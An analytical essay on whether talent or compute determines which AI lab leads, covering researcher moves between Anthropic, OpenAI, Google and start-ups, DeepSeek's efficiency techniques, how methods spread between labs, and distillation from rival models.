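When researchers change firms, the same people start working with different chips, colleagues and managers. If talent decides who leads, the lab that gains them should soon catch up with the one they left. Anthropic is the clearest case of people leaving the leading lab and starting a company that overtook it, but this took about three years and billions of dollars.

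### Four start-ups

None of the four companies below has published how much compute it has had, so the money each had raised is a rough substitute.

| Company | Founded | Early team | Money raised | First major model | Has it led the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | 7 founders | about $1 billion by March 2023 | Claude, March 2023 | yes, by March 2024 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 3 founders, about 18 people by its first model | €105 million by September 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | no |
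| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 founders, about 20 staff in early 2025 | $7 billion by August 2026 | apparently none by early December 2026 | no |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | about 30 | at least $2 billion by July 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | no |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. By the end of 2021, at least eight of the 31 people credited with GPT-3 worked at the new company. They included the first author, Tom Brown, as well as Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws.

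OpenAI kept its lead anyway. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, on the same day Anthropic released the first Claude, a weaker model. Claude 3 Opus did not pass GPT-4 in the user votes on LMArena until March 2024. Release dates make Anthropic look slower than it was, because it had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to do more safety testing.

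Money probably explains some of the delay. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, while OpenAI was training on Microsoft's chips. By the time Claude 3 came out, Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion between them. The lead moved only after Anthropic had both the researchers and the funding for chips.

Anthropic has stayed at or near the top since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that its Fable 5.2 tied OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's capability index and led it by three points on Artificial Analysis's. But the company now has thousands of employees and an enormous compute budget. Much of whatever the founders contributed to that position came through hiring, fundraising and choices about what to build.

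### Mistral

Mistral produced a good model much sooner but has never led. Its founders evidently brought a lot of skill from their previous employers. Arthur Mensch had worked on the Chinchilla study at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first LLaMA model at Meta. Five months after they founded the company, Mistral 7B beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model nearly twice its size, on every test that Mistral reported.

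In February 2024 Mistral Large scored 81.2 percent on the MMLU exam, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4, which was almost a year old. Mensch said Mistral Large cost less than €20 million to train, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Coming that close on perhaps a fifth of the money was impressive, but no Mistral model was among the top six on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. The first phase of the computing service Mistral announced in 2025 had 18,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic later got about 12 times as many from SpaceX in a single deal, though many of those were older.

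Meta suffered no obvious harm at first. Four of the 14 LLaMA authors had moved to Mistral by the autumn of 2023, yet Llama 3.1 came within 71 days of the frontier the following July. Meta's serious trouble began with Llama 4, two years after Mistral's founding. The departures may have done damage that took two years to appear, but the talent view can't be tested if any later failure counts as evidence for it.

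### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-found OpenAI, left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that for two years SSI published no research and had little on its website beyond a mission statement and a recruitment link. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in 2025.

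Sutskever has a coherent argument for working this way. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that more data, parameters and compute would still help, but that the field was returning to an age of research like the one before 2020. He also argued that SSI's disadvantage in research compute was smaller than it looked, because its rivals use so many of their chips to serve customers.

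SSI still has far less to spend on compute than Anthropic. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total fundraising at $7 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in two months of the third quarter of 2026.

In July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." If that is true, SSI was limited by ideas for its first two years and is now limited by compute. Outsiders can't check, because SSI has not published the research. An investor said that SSI planned to release its first model in August, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

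OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, four months after Sutskever left. It lists him among o1's foundational contributors, so the release isn't evidence that OpenAI could do without him. A model can take years to develop, so a firm may benefit from a researcher's work long after they leave.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several well-known OpenAI colleagues. Its first model, Inkling, is a fairer test than SSI because people can download and use it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is not the strongest available, open or closed.

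Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4. At the utilisation and price assumed earlier, that would cost about $25 million, just over 1 percent of the $2 billion the company had raised. Lack of money therefore did not prevent a larger final run, although experiments, staff and a shortage of available chips may have prevented one.

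The model did well for its size. On a test in which people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, it scored 1257, against 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1333 for the best Claude model. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer the Claude model's app to this model's about 61 percent of the time. But Thinking Machines Lab chose which results to publish, and this test covers only web design.

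Its staff drew on other developers' work as well as what they had learned at OpenAI. *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫, 2026) reports that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3 and that its later training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One co-founder had also left for Meta in October 2025, and two more had returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Inkling is therefore weak evidence of what the original founding team could have done together.

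### Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, has changed firms three times since 2021. He left Google that year to lead Character.AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded. Character.AI attracted millions of users but did not build a model that led the field. It had raised less than $200 million and made chatbots mainly for entertainment, so its record is weak evidence of what Shazeer could have done with Google's chips.

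In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for Character.AI's technology and to rehire Shazeer and key members of the team (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). That sum would have rented about 150,000 H100s for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, and about 15 months after his return, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Intelligence Index. The talent view predicts this, but Google had also merged its AI labs in 2023 and was concentrating its compute on Gemini.

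Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo et al., 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that he left shortly after telling one of his teams that Google was cutting the team's compute in favour of another project. His public statement gave no reason. If the cut caused the move, Google paid an extraordinary sum for a group of researchers and then lost their leader by giving one of his teams too little compute.

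Google's decline had begun before it lost Shazeer. 虎嗅网's *谷歌AI人才流失与Agent产品掉队* (2026) points out that in the seven months after Gemini 3, Google's only newer flagship model was the slightly different Gemini 3.1. Comparing Google before and after June 2026 would therefore exaggerate the effect of his departure. A lab already losing one index point a month to its rivals would, at that rate, lose six in half a year even if nobody resigned.

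More researchers left Google that summer. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic in the same week as Shazeer's move. In August, the two original technical co-leads of Gemini left to found a start-up, according to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026).

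Yet Google was back among the leaders in October with Gemini 4 Argon, four months after Shazeer left. The people who left probably worked on that model, so the full effect of losing them may not show until 2027. But a lab that depended on a few famous researchers would probably have struggled more than this.

It is also too early to tell what OpenAI has gained from Shazeer's move. Its pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, before he arrived. GPT-6.2 Astra came out five months after the move, but much of the work on it was presumably under way when he joined.

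### Why the moves are a poor experiment

Many researchers choose an employer partly for its chips. Hoodline's *Bay Area Brain Drain As Google AI Stars Bolt Over Chip Squeeze* (2026) relays accounts from former Google employees who founded companies to secure their own compute. Former staff told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that until fairly recently, models were small enough that a meaningful project needed much less compute. If the best researchers now join the labs with the most chips, those labs will tend to lead whether compute or talent matters more.

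The newsletter ARPU offers a different motive, that researchers leave Google to control their chips rather than to have more of them. This is plausible for those who leave to found start-ups, since no new company has as many chips as Google. A researcher who controls 5,000 chips may get more done than one who has to ask for a share of 500,000. In that case, a start-up's success might be due as much to freedom from Google's internal rules as to its founders' talent.

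Famous researchers also attract money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left Google in late 2025, and ARPU reports that his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised more than $1 billion. Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, has Alphabet as a founding investor and gets its compute from Google Cloud, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI人事动荡* (2026). A famous researcher's move may therefore change both the talent and the compute at the new firm.

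A supporter of the talent view can reasonably reply that this makes talent the original cause, because the lab would not have obtained the chips without the people. This explains Anthropic's start well. But it implies only that a lab needs talent to obtain compute, not that it can lead without compute. Investors can also mistake fame for skill, and SSI received its valuation long before anyone outside the company could judge its work.

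Another difficulty is that teams often move together. Dean left with three prominent colleagues, and Google's deal with Character.AI brought back several people at once. Research on Wall Street analysts suggests that this matters. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, 2008) followed star analysts who changed employers. On average, their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who moved with teammates, or to a firm with better capabilities, showed no significant decline. If AI researchers are similar, some of what looks like individual talent comes from the team and the firm.

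Leading researchers' failed start-ups attract less attention than Anthropic does. Inflection, which a co-founder of DeepMind helped to start in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in one round, but Microsoft hired most of its roughly 70 staff in 2024. Adept's founders included two of the transformer's inventors, and Amazon hired much of its team the same year. Neither company ever took the lead. If 20 start-ups with famous founders each had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the top, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88 percent. Anthropic's success is therefore compatible with rather poor odds for each new company.

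Unexpected deaths avoid some of these problems, because the researcher has not chosen to leave a declining lab or join a rich one. In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss is real but small compared with a tenfold difference in compute. However, the estimate excludes the dead scientists' own work, and a frontier lab that depends on a few people's decisions about enormous training runs could lose much more.

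## What have small teams achieved with little compute?

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests. Training it took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta had needed 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, as Willison pointed out, and V3 outperformed it on most tests. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, according to the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

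### How V3 saved compute

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.1 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million | 11.1 |
| Useful FLOP per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 |

V3 needed fewer chip-hours than Llama almost entirely because it uses fewer parameters for each token. Llama is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only a small part of its 671 billion. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called routed experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute, though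 it would probably have been better.

This design is hard to train because a router tends to favour a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers instead add a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses. They lower the bias after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raise it when the expert was underused.

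The experts also sit on different chips, so the model has to send data between them constantly. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that a simple method of sending this data could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. Even so, Epoch AI estimates utilisation at only about 23 percent.

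Low-precision arithmetic made up for much of that loss. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. This risks rounding errors because eight bits cover a narrow range. The software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and one unusually large value can push the rest of its group towards zero. DeepSeek used small groups, so that an extreme value would affect few others, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

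Epoch AI attributes V3's strong performance on so little compute to better model design and perhaps better data. It notes that V3 also beat Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek's best-known invention mainly saves memory, and it helps more with running a model than with training it. When a transformer writes an answer, it uses information about every earlier token. To avoid recalculating this information each time, the software stores two sets of numbers per token, the keys and values, in the KV cache. In a long conversation, the cache can fill a chip's memory and limit how many customers the chip can serve at once.

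With latent attention, the model stores one short vector instead and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

*c* = *W*_down × *h*

keys = *W*_up,K × *c*, values = *W*_up,V × *c*

Here *h* is the model's internal description of a token, *c* is the short vector, and the *W*s are matrices that the model learns in training. A small extra key records the token's position. Patel and colleagues say the method shrinks the cache by about 93.3 percent, which would let the same memory hold about 15 times as many conversations. The 93.3 percent figure comes from DeepSeek's comparison of its V2 model with one of its older models, so other changes probably contributed to the reduction.

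V3's attention method saves memory but requires more arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, attention in V3 takes as much calculation as the rest of the model once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. This is a good trade when memory is the bottleneck, as it often is when serving a model to users.

### Cheaper reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has to determine whether an answer was better than expected. The standard method, PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model to predict the score. That second model is typically about as large as the first. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek proposed a method called GRPO that does without it. The model answers each question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation:

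advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO removes one of PPO's two trained models but still generates all the answers, so it probably saves less than half of the compute. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1. During the main experiment, which produced a preliminary version called R1-Zero, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning and the data for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had taken. Reinforcement learning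 therefore took little compute at that scale, but it is unclear how much of this was due to GRPO, because DeepSeek did not repeat the full run with PPO.

### What DeepSeek really spent

DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025 many people took this to be the cost of building a frontier model. Technology shares fell, and Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value in one day, NBC New York reported. Months later, DeepSeek published a cost of only $294,000 for R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

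The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its training cost figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek mostly uses its own data centres, so somebody had to buy the chips rather than rent them for two months.

The figure for the training run itself is believable. Epoch AI checked it against the model's size, the amount of training text and the speed of the chips, and found no evidence of under-reporting. If anything, Epoch thought such a sparse model should have been cheaper to train.

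In the best public estimate, Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on computing at roughly $2.5 billion, with about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for running them. They believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for the Chinese market. The total overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and also uses them to serve customers and develop other models.

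A fairer cost estimate for V3 would include its share of research and staff. Final training runs made up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3's total compute bill was between $25 million and $58 million. A year's pay for 150 people at $200,000 each (a guess) would add $30 million, for a total of roughly $55 million to $90 million, or 10 to 16 times the famous number. The total could be higher if DeepSeek ran an unusual number of experiments. Patel and colleagues say latent attention alone took a team several months.

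The cost gap with American labs was also smaller than it seemed. Patel and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months before V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rates of algorithmic progress that most researchers consider plausible, six months would cut the cost of training a comparable model by perhaps a factor of two or three. Patel and colleagues also believe that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, in which case OpenAI had paid for part of the work.

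### FlashAttention and Muon

DeepSeek was small but had rich backers. FlashAttention came from a university group led by Tri Dao at Stanford, and its experiments would cost about $1,400 at the prices assumed earlier.

Attention compares every token with every other. For a text of 8,000 tokens, that makes a table of 64 million scores, and each layer computes many such tables. Older software wrote each table to the chip's main memory and then read it back, so the chip spent more time moving numbers than calculating. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in a small, very fast memory next to the processor, and keeps running totals so that it never has to store the whole table. The results are the same, apart from rounding.

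FlashAttention reduces training time, but it uses slightly more FLOP because it recalculates some numbers instead of storing them. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used implementation, but beat a highly tuned record for another model, BERT, by only 15 percent. The gain depends heavily on how good the existing software is and on the length of the text.

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training software that calculates how to change the parameters after each batch of text. Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 with help from a few online collaborators, in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Most optimisers treat each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the proposed change as a whole. A few directions usually dominate that change. Muon makes the directions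 more equal in size so that the model also learns from the weaker ones, and the extra calculation adds less than 1 percent to the FLOP.

Jordan's contest entry, which used the Muon optimiser, reached the target about 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. Nobody knew whether the gain would carry over to large models. Moonshot found that it did only after two changes, which were to shrink the parameters slightly at each step and to adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. With those changes, its 2025 experiments suggested that Muon could reach the same loss as AdamW, the standard optimiser, with about 52 percent of the compute. Moonshot then used a version of Muon for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

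Muon is a good example of what small teams can achieve with little compute. Each attempt in the contest took minutes, so people could try many ideas. But making Muon work at scale took a company with far more chips.

### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek has kept making its models more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the compute V3.2 needed for each new token, and a cache a tenth of the size. Training V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP (six times its 49 billion active parameters times its 33 trillion training tokens). That is about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

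A smaller model followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network split into two halves. Input passes mainly through the first half, which uses 8 billion parameters per token, while output uses 16 billion. This suits AI agents, which process far more text than they generate. Groups of layers also share one cache of 4-bit numbers.

Together with the earlier inventions, these changes reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. The cache for a million tokens now takes up less than a gigabyte, while the first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes, or the memory of five H100s.

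Training improved too. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro's. If each of V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion training tokens used all 16 billion parameters, pretraining took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better data as well as better design, but acknowledges that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

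### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

Epoch AI suggests that a lab with few chips has to gamble on ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a lab that trains enormous models has more to lose from a failed run and may prefer a recipe it trusts. Meta, for example, chose a dense design for Llama 3 partly for stability. It had reason to be cautious. After Meta switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4, SemiAnalysis listed problems with assigning tokens to experts among the causes of Behemoth's failure.

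DeepSeek-V3's communication system is the clearest case of scarcity shaping a design. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. H800s calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly, and the system was designed to hide the resulting delays. Engineers with H100s would have had less reason to spend months on this.

Still, I doubt that scarcity is the main explanation. If Patel and colleagues are right about the 50,000 chips, DeepSeek had more than 300 for each employee, and it promised unrestricted use of tens of thousands in its job adverts. Its individual researchers weren't short of compute, even though the company had less than OpenAI. Thousands of university groups have far fewer chips, and people remember the very few that have produced anything like FlashAttention. Shortages can also stop researchers from pursuing good ideas, since three-quarters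 of those in CSET's survey had revised projects at least sometimes because they lacked compute.

Rich labs have strong reasons to be efficient too. A method that halves the cost of serving models is worth billions of dollars a year to a company with Anthropic's compute bill. DeepSeek seems to have had a talented team, enough chips for experiments, and freedom to redesign everything from the network to the communication software. A shortage of compute may have directed that effort without causing it.

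### Who gains most from these inventions?

A method that every lab adopts can still widen a rich lab's lead if it works better at larger scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that a University of Chicago team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. FlashAttention and two other improvements together had the same effect as 3.5 times as much compute. A method that saves memory in attention gave no training benefit, although it had become important in larger models.

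Josephson thinks that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques also work best at scale. That seems right for mixtures of experts, which make little sense until a model is too big to run densely. But the team relied on published results for these, because testing a full mixture of experts was beyond its budget. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often predict large-scale gains from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, which most outsiders don't have.

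Methods that let companies serve models with fewer chips also favour those with many customers. DeepSeek published latent attention in 2024, and rivals that used more chips for serving could free more of them by adopting it.

A small lab can gain an advantage only from methods its rivals don't yet know, and DeepSeek's rivals may already have known some of its methods. Patel and colleagues say that leading US labs were already training with 8-bit numbers. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, though it published few test results. In early 2025, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency. Latent attention seems to be an exception. Patel and colleagues say that the leading labs had not achieved it and that it caught their attention. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a method was new, because a lab that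 had already discovered it would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### What the richest labs invented

Epoch AI points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek's work builds on research from both labs. Its models use mixture of experts, which Google researchers developed in its modern form, and its training algorithm, GRPO, is a simplified version of OpenAI's PPO. On this record, small groups have mostly made known approaches cheaper, and new approaches have more often come from rich labs.

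One H100 could repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper in about two days, so Google's advantage in 2017 was probably its researchers, whom its wealth helped to attract, rather than its compute. Work on scaling laws needs more compute, because measuring how performance changes with model size requires training many models, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

Reasoning models needed both talent and compute. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and the additional training took little compute. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion parameters before scaling it up. But reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already strong, and with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, a model that gets every answer wrong learns nothing. A group without a base model like DeepSeek's V3 could have run the same algorithm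 and concluded that it didn't work.

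## How fast does algorithmic know-how spread between labs?

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. If most good methods spread that quickly, talented researchers help the whole field, and the ranking of firms depends mainly on compute. But a firm with better researchers can stay ahead of rivals with more chips if methods stay secret for years.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress shows roughly how much a secret is worth. Suppose one lab invents every improvement and its rivals copy each one after a fixed delay. The inventor's advantage is then equivalent to having this many times as much compute:

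| Delay before rivals copy | If efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 9 | 100 |

If algorithmic know-how takes four months to reach rival labs, that delay could easily decide which of two labs with similar budgets is ahead, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

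### How methods travel

Know-how spreads fastest through papers. Every rival could read about DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe and DeepSeek's latent attention on the day each was published, and Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. Open-weight models reveal more than papers because anyone can inspect and test the network, but they don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments.

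Researchers who change firms can save their new employer months of work by explaining which ideas didn't help at their old one, even if they take no files with them. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days.

A product release can also reveal that a method works. When OpenAI announced o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and did not explain how it had trained the model. But it disclosed that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more thinking time. Rivals no longer had to wonder whether the idea was worth a large share of their chips. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible.

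Some know-how spreads through theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. It is hard to say how much theft has helped any lab, because successful thieves keep what they took secret.

### Four months, seven months, five weeks

| Original | First shown | Follower | Released | Lag |
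|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | about 7 months |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1 | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |
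| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3 | mid-July 2026 | about 5 weeks |

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, a similar system, knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, such as its use of attention and the kind of module that produced the final structure. DeepMind did not publish the exact network or the training methods until the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind. A small team could therefore achieve most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy from an outline of its design, but the details DeepMind had withheld probably improved accuracy a lot.

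The lags after o1 are harder to interpret because release dates can overstate how long rivals need to copy a method and understate how long the inventor had it to itself. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks, yet Anthropic released no reasoning model for five months. OpenAI also had the method before it announced o1. Press reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q*, widely regarded as o1's forerunner. Counting from then, DeepSeek's lag was 14 months.

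The most recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose benchmark results rivalled those of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Five weeks is too short for Moonshot to have seen Fable 5, planned a response and pretrained a large model, so most of the work on K3 must have begun earlier. If the agencies are right, Fable 5's outputs could have helped only in the later stages of training.

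The table covers only methods that spread. It would omit a technique that one lab discovered in 2024 and still keeps secret, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

### How distillation works

Distillation copies what a model can do without requiring the copier to know how its developer trained it. In the original version, a student model learns to match all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens:

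student's loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 6 percent as the capital of Australia, the student learns to match both numbers. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only the written answer, "Canberra". A competitor can still train on millions of these answers, and people in the industry call that distillation too.

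DeepSeek passed R1's abilities to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family through ordinary training on about 800,000 written examples, according to its paper. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI instead lists the method as distillation with full probabilities.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
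|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The compute figures for the Qwen models assume that Alibaba trained each on 18 trillion tokens, the most it reported for the family.

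Training the 32-billion-parameter model for one pass through the 4 billion tokens would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. At the utilisation and price assumed earlier, that would cost about $1,700, plus the cost of generating the examples. For a model this small, distillation was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size the second way, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA, well below the distilled version.

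But models trained on R1's examples still depended on their own pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model used slightly more pretraining compute than R1 and did worse on all three tests. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as much, and it came within 5 points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. The amount of pretraining compute saved therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the savings were several-fold for GPQA and several orders of magnitude for MATH, compared with models trained without R1's examples.

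Broader tests suggest a smaller gain. Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models do much worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

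Epoch AI bases its guess of a severalfold gain on this patchy evidence. It doubts that a student model a hundredth of its teacher's size could match the teacher across a broad range of tasks. A lab that wants a good reasoning model probably also has to build its own tasks and run reinforcement learning on them, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, has argued.

### The accusations of 2026

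In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

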